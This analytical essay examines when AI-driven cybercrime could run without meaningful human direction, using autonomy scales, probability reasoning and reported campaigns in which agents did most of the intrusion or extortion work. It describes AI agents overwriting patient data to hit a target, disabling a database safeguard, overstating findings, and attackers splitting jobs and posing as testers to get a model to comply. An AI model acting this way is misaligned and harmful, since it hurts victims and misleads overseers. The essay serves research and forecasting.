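# Forecasts of when AI-driven crime will run without meaningful human direction

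## When human choices explain an AI-driven crime, and when they do not

AI-driven crime is crime in which AI agents do work that criminals used to do themselves or paid other criminals to do. Most of the discussion is about computer crime, in which attackers break into a network, steal or lock the data, and demand money from the owner. Criminals and state-backed hackers now let agents carry out large parts of these operations, and security companies, forecasters and researchers have predicted when agents will run an entire operation without meaningful human direction. Their predictions are hard to compare because people use "meaningful human direction" to mean different things. A person can direct a crime by telling the agent what to do, or by standing ready to stop it. Someone who only rents the server and hopes for money is also involved, but much less.

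An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The software gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, such as running commands on a computer or opening web pages. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops the loop. A campaign is a whole criminal operation, from choosing victims and preparing servers to collecting the money or data. Its operator is the person or group on whose behalf it runs, however little they do.

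How much an agent does alone depends partly on how people set it up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers designed it to work without the user's involvement, which is separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a calculator program that runs unattended all day has a lot. Their scale has five levels. At the first, the user plans and the agent helps on request. At the second, they share the work, and at the third, the user only comments on the agent's plans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the user at the fourth level as an approver, whom the agent consults when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and at the fifth as an observer, while the agent makes every decision. The scale covers what the user does while the agent works, but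 for a crime it also matters how much the user had already specified in the opening request.

### The stages of a campaign

Ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, shows most clearly what people decided before AI agents arrived. Microsoft (2022) coined the term "human-operated ransomware" for attacks in which people make decisions at every stage, based on what they find in the victim's network. Earlier ransomware had spread indiscriminately. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper from Britain's NCSC and National Crime Agency, traces the trade from the first stolen password to the conversion of the ransom into cash. Adding the criminals' aim and preparations to that sequence gives a campaign eight stages.

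| Stage | What the criminals do | What a person has usually decided |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Settle on extortion, theft, spying or sabotage | Whether to commit the crime at all |
| Choice of victim | Pick organisations, often from networks already open to them | Which are worth the effort, and which to leave alone |
| Servers and accounts | Rent hosting, open accounts, buy or write malicious software | What to buy and from whom |
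| Break-in | Use a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw | Which way in to try |
| Spread through the network | Gain wider privileges and reach more machines | What to do next, given the defences they meet |
| Theft or encryption | Copy out data, delete backups, lock files | When to strike, and whether to lock files or only steal them |
| Extortion | Demand payment and threaten to publish | How much to ask and when to settle |
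| Cashing out | Turn cryptocurrency into spendable money | Which exchange or launderer to trust |

Other lists are shorter. CERT NZ's *Lifecycle of a ransomware incident*, from New Zealand's government cyber response team, starts when the attacker looks for a way in and ends with the ransom demand. Sources that call an attack "end-to-end", meaning that it covers every stage, also disagree on whether setup, choice of victim and payment count as stages.

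Even without AI, one person rarely made all these choices. Access brokers break into networks in bulk and sell access to them, typically for thousands of dollars. A ransomware group supplies the encrypting software and the payment site. An "affiliate", in effect the group's customer, carries out the intrusion and shares the ransom with the group. According to Microsoft, some affiliates neither know nor care how the systems they buy access to were first compromised.

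Criminals also choose victims less deliberately than news coverage suggests. The NCSC and National Crime Agency report that criminals gain most initial access opportunistically and filter it later for organisations likely to pay. A Microsoft sample from 2021 and 2022 illustrates this filtering: of 2,500 potential targets, 60 encountered activity linked to known ransomware attackers, 20 were compromised and one suffered a successful ransomware attack. So "a human chose the victim" has often meant that someone looked through a list of already accessible networks and judged which organisations would pay. This is a real decision, though a fairly limited one, and an AI agent that does the same sorting should be compared against it.

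### Explaining the harm and checking it

Human choices explain the harm from an AI-driven crime when the agent did what someone told it to do. They can also act as a check on the harm, if someone could have vetoed a step before it happened. A crime can involve either of these roles without the other.

The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 combined encryption with the ability to spread from machine to machine without anyone choosing each victim or reviewing each infection. Human choices still explain the damage, because a fixed program does what its programmers wrote, including their mistakes. A forecast that predicts only an attack that runs with no person controlling it therefore describes something that happened years before AI agents could do any of this work.

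The opposite case is an operator who asks an agent to make money and reads its plan before it starts. The operator can refuse a plan to rob a clinic, but the idea still came from the agent. Ransomware groups have long had roughly this kind of check on their affiliates. Many forbid attacks on hospitals or critical infrastructure, and the NCSC and National Crime Agency found that some groups vet the victim before they hand over the software, while others only punish the affiliate afterwards. In both cases, the affiliate has often already broken in by the time the group acts.

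A person can also have the power to veto an AI's actions and rarely use it. Some of the best figures on this come from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take individual steps but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The high approval rate proves little, since most of those steps were probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment, which replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it, and the figure was about 5% when the command came after 50 or more other requests.

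However, people who approve fewer steps may not be checking less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. None of these people were criminals, and a criminal with money at stake might be more attentive or less. Still, the figures are a good reason not to count approvals as decisions. A human decision point is a moment in a campaign when a person's choice changes what happens next, so approving a step by reflex is not one. A nominal operator is one whose choices no longer make a real difference to what the campaign does.

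### Screening off

Probability theory offers a more exact way to say that human choices explain a harm. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea of "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once you know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely even if the barometer is broken and its mercury doesn't move, so the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

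Applied to an AI agent, the question is whether human instructions screen off the AI's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act one way or another where it has a choice. They do when

P(harm | instructions, AI dispositions) = P(harm | instructions).

The left side is the probability of harm given the operator's instructions and the model's dispositions, and the right side is the probability given the instructions alone. If the two are equal, the dispositions add no information. Reichenbach's condition is P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and dividing both sides by P(B | C) gives the version above, with harm as A, dispositions as B and instructions as C. The barometer example is similar only in this relation between probabilities. The operator's instructions need not cause the model's dispositions in the way that air pressure moves the mercury.

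Suppose two models are equally skilled, but one is cautious and the other reckless. A first operator dictates the attack, specifying the company, the stolen password, the files and the ransom. The probability of harm, to use an invented number, is 0.30 with either model. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the password still works, and once we know the instructions, learning which model the operator used doesn't change the estimate.

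A second operator's only instruction is "make money". The cautious model looks for legal work and causes harm with probability 0.02. The reckless model finds that extortion is profitable and causes harm with probability 0.25. If each model is equally likely to be in use, someone who knows only the instruction should expect harm with probability 0.135. Learning which model was used would change that estimate to 0.02 or 0.25, so the instructions do not screen off the models' dispositions.

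The same reasoning can help identify which model caused a harm. Suppose harm has occurred and nobody knows which model was responsible. In the first case, the odds stay even. In the second, the probability that it was the reckless model rises from 50% to about 93% (0.125 divided by 0.135). The distinction therefore affects what people can learn about AI systems from an incident.

The first case assumes that the cautious model obeys, which is often false because many models refuse openly criminal requests. When one model refuses and another complies, their dispositions matter even under the most detailed orders. The first case fits an operator who has removed the model's refusals or disguised the purpose of each step.

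Nobody has run this comparison on real crimes, but Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran a similar one on simulated office work in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models the same 40 jobs, each with rules to follow and a performance target that gave the agent an incentive to break them. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database held 30 eligible patients and 25 whose lab result was slightly too high. One model overwrote those 25 results so that the patients qualified, though nobody had told it to falsify anything.

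When the user stressed the target in the prompt, the share of runs with such violations ranged from 0% for the best model to 56.4% for the worst. When the user insisted on the target, the range was 0% to 69.2%. The change in wording shifted no model's rate by more than 17.5 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than how firmly the user put the request. Both wordings name an outcome and leave the method open, so they resemble "make money" rather than the dictated attack. The comparison is limited because the models differ in skill as well as disposition, and because the prompts included instructions to obey the law, which a criminal's would not. Still, it is decent evidence that when an instruction names only an outcome, much of what happens depends on the model.

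### Misuse, misalignment and the ground between them

Misuse is harm that happens because a person directed the AI to cause it. Misalignment, in the sense that matters for crime, is harm that happens because the AI pursued something no person directed it to pursue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line based on who has the bad intent, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. A warning shot is a harmful but limited event that leads people to take a larger AI risk seriously before a catastrophe.

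An attack that the operator dictates is clearly misuse, but an extortion by an agent told only to "make money" is harder to classify. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the AI brings about and what its ill-meaning user wants. If the operator would welcome the extortion, the agent has served the operator's interests well, even though nobody directed it to extort anyone. If the operator would be horrified, the same act looks much more like misalignment. Shah and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and that many real scenarios will mix them. We can avoid choosing a label by asking whether, given the instructions, the AI's dispositions made any further difference to whether the crime happened, because the answer can be a matter of degree.

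### Which decisions a forecast means

Most campaigns will fall between the two invented operators. A third operator might name the victim and the sum to demand but let the agent choose the method. In this example, also invented, harm is 0.20 with the cautious model and 0.28 with the reckless one. The gap between the models is 0.08, compared with zero when the operator dictates the orders and 0.23 when the order is "make money". There is less human direction as the gap widens, but no particular width marks where it ends.

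Operators also choose what an agent can access and what it is permitted to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists access and permissions among the conditions that shape how much damage an AI system could do outside human control, including whether it can reach the internet, rent computing power, open accounts or move money. An operator who types a two-word instruction but connects the agent to a funded cryptocurrency wallet and a set of stolen passwords has still shown a good deal about what the agent is for.

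The number of decisions a person makes is a poor guide to how much those decisions explain a crime. Someone who makes a single choice, to attack a particular hospital during a particular week, may determine more of the harm than someone who approves 400 commands without reading them. The useful test is what would have happened had the person chosen differently. If much the same campaign would have gone ahead anyway, with another model or on another evening, the person's decision explains little of the crime.

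A person might tell an agent to make money, rent it a server and later cash out the proceeds, while the agent picks the victims, breaks in and negotiates the ransom. No human would have taken part in the stages on CERT NZ's list, but the longer list would include the human's work in setting the aim, providing the server and cashing out. A forecast that such crime will "run without humans" by a given year would therefore be true by the first list and false by the second. To be testable, the forecast has to specify which stages it covers and whether setting the original aim, or holding a veto without using it, counts as direction.

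## Milestones that would show the operator has become nominal

Published definitions of an autonomous cyberattack differ in which decisions the agent makes, and most describe what an AI system can do rather than who decided what in a real crime. They are still a good place to start because AI companies already delay or restrict models based on some of them.

### What the published definitions require

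The most demanding definition comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* defines such agents, or "HACCAs", as those that can carry out an entire attack without meaningful human direction. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the same researchers, adds a minimum level of skill. The agent must be able to manage operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An agent that ran petty extortion unsupervised from start to finish would not be a HACCA, although its operator might be entirely nominal.

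A HACCA can also have an operator who is firmly in charge, so the arrival of HACCAs would not show that operators had become nominal. The article treats loss of control as a separate danger and otherwise assumes that states deploy these agents deliberately and keep "meaningful control over their conduct". This is reasonable, since a government could set the objective, rule out some targets and keep a way to stop the agent without directing the attack itself.

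Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) give a looser description in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, published by the research organisation RAND. They advise governments on AI systems that can plan and execute offensive cyber operations, but regard the systems' precise capabilities and timing as unknown. Such a system needs some ability to reason, tools to act with and freedom to act without approval, but a person could still have chosen the victim and the purpose.

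AI companies' safety frameworks are more specific, because they state which model abilities oblige the company to add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days (flaws with no fix available yet) and build working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal".

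That last condition comes closest to an operator who says only "make money", though a person has still supplied the goal and may have named the target. A model can also be Critical without meeting that condition. OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level in September 2026, and the evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) mostly concerns finding and exploiting flaws in software such as browsers and operating systems, rather than running campaigns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the designation as the ability to find and exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step", which would be true even if a person had decided everything except the steps.

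The framework also lists abilities that OpenAI is studying but does not yet formally track. One is carrying out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. Another is "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model survives, copies itself, acquires resources, resists shutdown and commits crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A forecast about human direction has to separate acting on instructions from acting on its own initiative, though OpenAI has good reason to treat them alike because the harm is the same. The framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an agent could run ordinary ransomware attacks for years without reaching it. These wordings may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite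 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, places its cyber levels under misuse and covers misalignment separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. This separation helps a company assign safeguards, but if an operator asks an agent only for money and the agent commits a crime to get it, the crime falls partly into both categories.

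According to Feng and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 policy relied partly on whether a model could complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research or earning its own revenue. They object to a simple pass or fail on such tasks because an agent that earns money alone is about as risky as one that needs only a quick approval, yet only the first would pass. On their scale of five user roles, the first agent's user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot redirect it, and the second's is an approver. A criminal who approves everything would count as an approver but could still be a nominal operator. The user can also be another AI agent, so even a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that a person took part.

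Graded scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. A single level describes one task better than a whole campaign, because the same operator might only observe the break-in and then work closely with the agent on the ransom negotiation.

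### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

"Meaningful human control" became a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it more exactly with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

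Criminals rarely act for moral reasons, so for crime the tracking condition has to cover whatever the operator cares about. Suppose an operator wants money but fears the police attention that would follow an attack on a hospital. An agent tracks that reason if it avoids hospitals because of the operator's fear and would stop avoiding them if the fear went away. It may never need to ask the operator. If an agent avoids hospitals only because its developer trained it to, it will behave the same way, but it isn't tracking the operator's reasons. An operator's silence during a campaign is therefore weak evidence that they have become nominal.

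The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. Someone who gives an agent a set of stolen passwords and tells it to make money, knowing that it will probably rob somebody, is responsible for the robbery, but they may have had no influence on who lost money, how much or by what method. An operator can be fully to blame and still be nominal, so the culprit investigators find may not have made the decisions.

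### Seven decisions that can pass to the agent

None of these definitions separates all the decisions in a campaign, so the checklist below combines them with the stages of a ransomware attack. No organisation has adopted it. A decision has passed to the agent when the agent makes it in practice and no person's choice would have changed it. Showing that a model could have made it is not enough.

| Decision | Evidence an investigator could have | What could look the same |
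|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical steps | Logs in which the agent reads a result and changes course | A script with many branches, or a person steering through another channel |
| 2. Which flaws to use | Logs in which the agent compares several ways in | A toolkit that contains only one working exploit |
| 3. Which victims | The agent's own ranking of candidates, and instructions that name nobody | A shortlist that a person or an access broker drew up |
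| 4. Servers, accounts and credentials | Rental and registration records that match the agent's logs | Accounts that the operator opened beforehand |
| 5. Extortion terms and payment | Negotiation messages, and transfers that the agent's software signed | A chatbot working from a price list, with a person holding the wallet key |
| 6. Starting the next campaign | A new campaign that begins after the agent reviews the last one, with no human login or message | A timer |
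| 7. The aim itself | An opening instruction that leaves the kind of activity open, and logs of the agent weighing alternatives | A model that somebody trained for crime, or an instruction that investigators never found |

Different people hold the evidence for these milestones. A victim's records show which commands ran and when, but seldom who chose them. A company that hosts the model may have the operator's instructions and the agent's replies. If the criminals run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines, there is no such company, and investigators have to obtain the server or the operator's messages. Most cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program authorised them. An agent's control of the technical steps is therefore the easiest milestone to document, and its choice of the aim is the hardest. Even if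 all seven decisions passed to agents on the same day, the public would probably learn about the technical ones first.

Commands that arrive faster than anyone can type rule out a person at the keyboard, but not an ordinary script. Recovery from an unexpected failure is more informative than speed. If a stolen password fails and the agent reads the error message, finds a forgotten backup server and gets in that way, a fixed program probably wasn't responsible. A person could still have suggested the backup server in a separate conversation, so the investigator would need to see all the agent's instructions to be confident that no one did.

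Choosing which flaw to exploit often means choosing the pool of victims too. An operator who buys an exploit for one brand of office router has limited the campaign to organisations that own that router. An agent that then attacks 40 of them has chosen victims only within that group, as affiliates do when they pick from an access broker's stock. Investigators who recover the instructions could test how much the agent contributed by running them again in a simulated network with several different models. If each model picked different victims from the same candidates, the selection came largely from the model. If all of them picked the same ones, the operator's instructions or the list of candidates probably determined the selection. This test is limited because a model may act differently in a simulation and the original version may no longer be available.

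When an agent rents servers or opens accounts, a hosting company might ask for an identity document, and the agent might then ask its operator to hold one up to a camera. The operator has done some work, but the agent decided which company to use and why. An agent may also set the ransom and agree to a discount while a person holds the key to the wallet and so decides who profits from the extortion.

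The easiest milestone to fake is an agent choosing the criminal aim itself. An arrested operator has a motive to claim that the agent thought of the crime, and someone selling a criminal tool has a motive to understate how much supervision it needs. An investigator would need to examine what the operator typed, what the agent could reach, and whether anyone had altered the model, because an operator's intent can also show in the access they grant.

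### The removal test

A separate test is whether the whole campaign would continue unchanged if the operator vanished for a month. A ransomware attack usually finishes within that time, so the agent would have to start another for the campaign to continue. Testing an espionage campaign requires a longer absence because a single intrusion can last for months. According to the Just Security article, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks in the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management.

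The simple version of the test gives wrong answers in several situations. For example, WannaCry, a self-spreading worm, would have passed it. The test is more useful if something goes wrong during the month, such as a hosting company closing the main server or the victims fixing the flaw that the campaign relied on. A campaign that then finds a new server or a new way in, while still pursuing its original goal, has done something a worm can't.

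An operator can appear essential to a campaign even though they decide nothing. For example, if their only remaining job is to pay the server bill, the campaign stops when they vanish because the server goes offline. One test is to imagine replacing them with someone who carries out every errand the agent requests but offers no opinions. If the campaign would go on as before, the original operator was nominal.

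The removal test can also mislead when the operator gave detailed orders. If an operator dictates the whole attack and then disappears, the campaign passes the test even though the harm follows from their instructions. The test detects whether anyone's continuing choices matter, but only the instructions can show how much the operator decided in advance. An operator is fully nominal when their absence changes nothing and their original instructions left the important decisions open.

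Investigators will rarely see a clean version of this experiment, because police who arrest an operator normally try to stop the campaign too. Gaps in the operator's activity are better evidence. If server records show that nobody logged in for five weeks while the agent chose six new victims and replaced a blocked account, the operator wasn't directing it during that time, unless they were sending instructions by another route.

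Researchers can build a version of the test in a laboratory. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user answers its requests for approval. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, and the involvement increases until the agent reaches that rate. The result is the minimum human help the agent needs. A criminal may provide much more than this, out of caution or greed, so the evaluation can show when operators could stop directing the agent but not whether they have.

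### Why a percentage is a poor substitute

Reports of AI-driven attacks often state what share of the work the AI did. The same Just Security article puts that share at 80 to 90% for one Chinese state-sponsored campaign. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, calls this campaign the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The meaning of such a percentage depends on what the investigators counted, so it may be no more exact than the word "autonomous".

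In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 actions, a person takes 20 and the agent takes 980, so the campaign is 98% automated by number of actions. If each human action takes ten minutes and the agent's actions take 100 minutes in total, the campaign is only about 33% automated by time. If the agent then checks 9,000 more internet addresses for a known flaw and finds nothing, the share by number of actions rises to 99.8%, although the person's decisions and the harm to victims are unchanged.

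The automated share can also fall while the operator becomes less important. Suppose the agent in the original campaign takes over all 20 choices but asks its operator to solve 300 of the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Humans now perform 300 of 1,300 actions, and the automated share drops to about 77%. But the campaign has gone from substantial human direction to none, because the agent now makes all the decisions. So it is more useful for an investigator to report which decisions a person made, even if the list is incomplete, than to calculate a share of the work.

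### Why the milestones need not arrive in order

The checklist runs roughly from small choices to large ones, but agents may take them over in a different order, depending largely on what the operator is bad at or dislikes. A skilled hacker who dislikes haggling might hand over the extortion first and keep the break-in. A novice with a grudge against a former employer would still choose the victim but hand over every technical step.

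The agent may take over choosing the aim before it takes over anything else. An operator who types "make money" leaves that choice to the agent from the first message, while a hosting company's identity check may keep a person involved in renting servers for years afterwards. The agent can also seem to take over starting the next campaign early, because a timer is enough to launch one. It has taken over that decision only when it judges whether another campaign is worthwhile and could decide against it.

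Some of the decisions constrain others. An agent with no money of its own cannot rent a server, so it has to steal access to one, and the flaws it can exploit limit the victims it can reach. These links make certain combinations more likely but don't impose a fixed order. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't impose one either, since a model can reach it through skill at exploiting flaws alone or by carrying out a whole attack from a broad goal.

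Decisions can also return to people. If hosting companies began to require live video from every new customer, operators would have to appear on camera again or pay someone else to do it. A gang whose agent had accepted too low a ransom might take back the negotiations the next day. A milestone observed in one campaign therefore shows only that an agent took over that decision once. A forecast about crime in general also has to state how many campaigns must meet the milestone and for how long.

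## How much humans decided in the campaigns reported so far

Since August 2025, AI and security companies have reported at least six campaigns in which agents did much of the work. All six had a human operator, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered. The evidence of how much the operators decided varies. Anthropic could read what its users typed to its models, while researchers at Google and Sysdig worked mostly from the victims' systems or from a server that the attackers had left exposed. If Anthropic found no human instruction for a step, that is stronger evidence that the agent chose the step itself than a missing instruction would be in the other cases.

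### Two campaigns in Anthropic's own records

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to copy, worked out ransoms from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes.

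On that account, the agent handled part of the extortion as well as many of the technical steps. Three months later, Anthropic described the agent's role more modestly when comparing the campaign with a newer one. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the attacker in the earlier case started from compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff reach a company's network from outside, and that people were still "very much in the loop". The two descriptions can both be true, because an agent can propose a ransom that a person then accepts or changes. But Anthropic's emphasis changed when it made the comparison, so it is safer to treat the extortion decisions as shared between the agent and people.

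The newer campaign was an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, run by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers built a framework in which Claude divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to other copies of itself. Other software tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences.

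People made several decisions in each attack. They gave Claude the target, and after Claude had explored the target's systems and found a flaw, they approved exploiting it. They also authorised using stolen credentials to go further into the network and made the final choice of which data to take and keep. In its shorter announcement of the case, Anthropic put the number at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

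The estimate Just Security cited, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, comes from this case. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of Claude's requests, which reached several per second at the peak. In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. People accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, but they decided whether to break in and what to steal.

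Anthropic gives no figure for how often the operators refused a step, but they probably did more than approve steps without review. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

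GTG-1002 clearly meets the first item on the checklist, the technical steps. It meets the second only in part, because Claude found the flaws and wrote the exploits but needed permission to use them. People chose the victims and the purpose, and they hid that purpose from Claude in each job. Their instructions therefore explain most of the harm, much as if they had dictated the attack.

### Credential theft in under six hours

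The Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) reports an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced it to an attacker who was probably after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a team of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials, and they fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

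Accounts of the case differ on who broke in. CyberInsider reports that the attacker compromised the cloud systems before combining the chatbot, prompt and instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents compromised the cloud system themselves, then planned, built and carried out the theft. CyberInsider's version is probably right, because it sets out the order of events, while ITPro's compresses everything into one sentence. If so, a person gained access before the agents took over.

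The agents worked from playbooks, which are written instructions the attacker had prepared. A plain-language playbook is looser than a script because the agent has to work out how to apply it to each system, but it can still fix many decisions in advance. A person who specified which services to scan and which credentials to look for made those decisions, even if they didn't supervise the theft. The AI's share of the decisions is much larger if the chatbot drafted the playbooks from a one-line request.

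News coverage emphasised that the whole operation took less than six hours. That speed is weak evidence of how little humans directed it, because an operator who checked on the agents every ten minutes could have intervened more than 30 times. The evidence that the agents recovered from errors without help is more useful, and it is enough to meet the first item on the checklist. No comparable evidence shows that they chose the aim or decided what to do with the credentials, which are worth money only once somebody uses or sells them.

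### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig announced what it considers the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning extortion that a language model drives from end to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) traces the attack to a known flaw in an internet-facing tool for building AI applications. The agent searched the machine running that tool for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and explored the surrounding network. Its main target was a separate server that held a database and the settings for the victim's other software. The agent encrypted 1,342 settings records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases. It claimed in code comments that it had backed up the data first, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

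Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, the pieces of code that the attacker sent to the compromised machines. Comments in them explained each step in ordinary language and ranked databases by expected return, which people rarely do in code they will use once. The attack's recovery from errors is better evidence of automation. After the agent created an administrator account and failed to log in to it, it took 12 seconds to start testing two possible causes. Within 31 seconds of the failure, it sent a 15-line correction that replaced the faulty step, and the next login worked. Later, when the server refused to delete a database because other data depended on it, the agent switched off the check responsible and tried again. Each repair fitted the specific fault, and a person would have struggled to diagnose the login problem and write the fix in half a minute.

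There is much less evidence about the operator. The agent logged in to the database server with administrator credentials that Sysdig never saw it steal, so somebody may have supplied them. Sysdig later said that a person had chosen the victim, provided the servers and pointed the operation at its target. "End-to-end" therefore accurately describes the intrusion, from the first break-in to the ransom note, but not the whole campaign.

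It is harder to tell who decided on the payment terms. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which appears throughout the text that language models learn from. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, with each deposit immediately moved to other accounts. Clark suggests that the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a stranger owns the wallet and collects any payments, or that the operator may control the wallet and have given the agent its address. Sysdig could not tell which explanation was right because it never saw the agent's instructions or configuration.

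If the model made up the address, no person chose where the ransom would go, so the agent had taken over part of the extortion. The operator would also have earned nothing. The agent seems to have been similarly careless with the encryption key. It generated the key at random and displayed it once, but didn't save or send it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. An agent trying to get its operator paid would have kept the key, at least if the operator wanted a reputation for returning data. These mistakes suggest that nobody was checking the work closely, but they could equally come from an operator who wanted destruction and cared little about the ransom.

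JADEPUFFER therefore meets the first item on the checklist and part of the second, since the agent tried several ways into the settings software at once and dropped those that failed. In sessions weeks apart, Sysdig also saw the agent read and act on text planted on its target, but it isn't clear whether the agent or a person started the later sessions.

### exploit_agent and the staging server

The strongest claim came in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Otto's source is the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In the sentence Otto quotes from it, Google makes a narrower claim, that attackers used AI tools to "fully automate vulnerability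 discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the code to exploit it, and using that code to get into organisations. All three belong to the break-in, one of the eight stages of a ransomware campaign.

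The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. The changes show where the flaw is in copies that haven't been updated. Several language models work out how to exploit the flaw, and the system then launches the attack without asking for approval. Flaws like these are called n-days because the fix is already public. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Google thinks attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models than hunting for unknown flaws.

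Google's evidence came from an exposed staging server, where the attackers kept the framework, data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells (hidden pages that let an attacker control a website). One script removed web shells left by rival attackers. The server's contents are strong evidence that somebody built a system with no approval step and used it against real organisations. The scripts are weaker evidence of how much the system did on its own after the break-in, because a person could have run them.

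The server also held signs of a person's choices. The victim data came mostly from French websites in media, entertainment and education, although the system studied software used worldwide, so someone probably gave it a list of targets or a rule for choosing them. The configuration file contained a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the keys for the language models there, "not in the chat", so someone had to open accounts with AI companies or otherwise obtain keys. The mention of a chat might mean that the operator could also send the system instructions, but an AI coding assistant could have written the comment for whoever was building the system.

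Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful than most headlines when he told Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step", which leaves room for a person to have chosen the targets and the purpose. It is still a real change. Riley notes that two months earlier Google had said it had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

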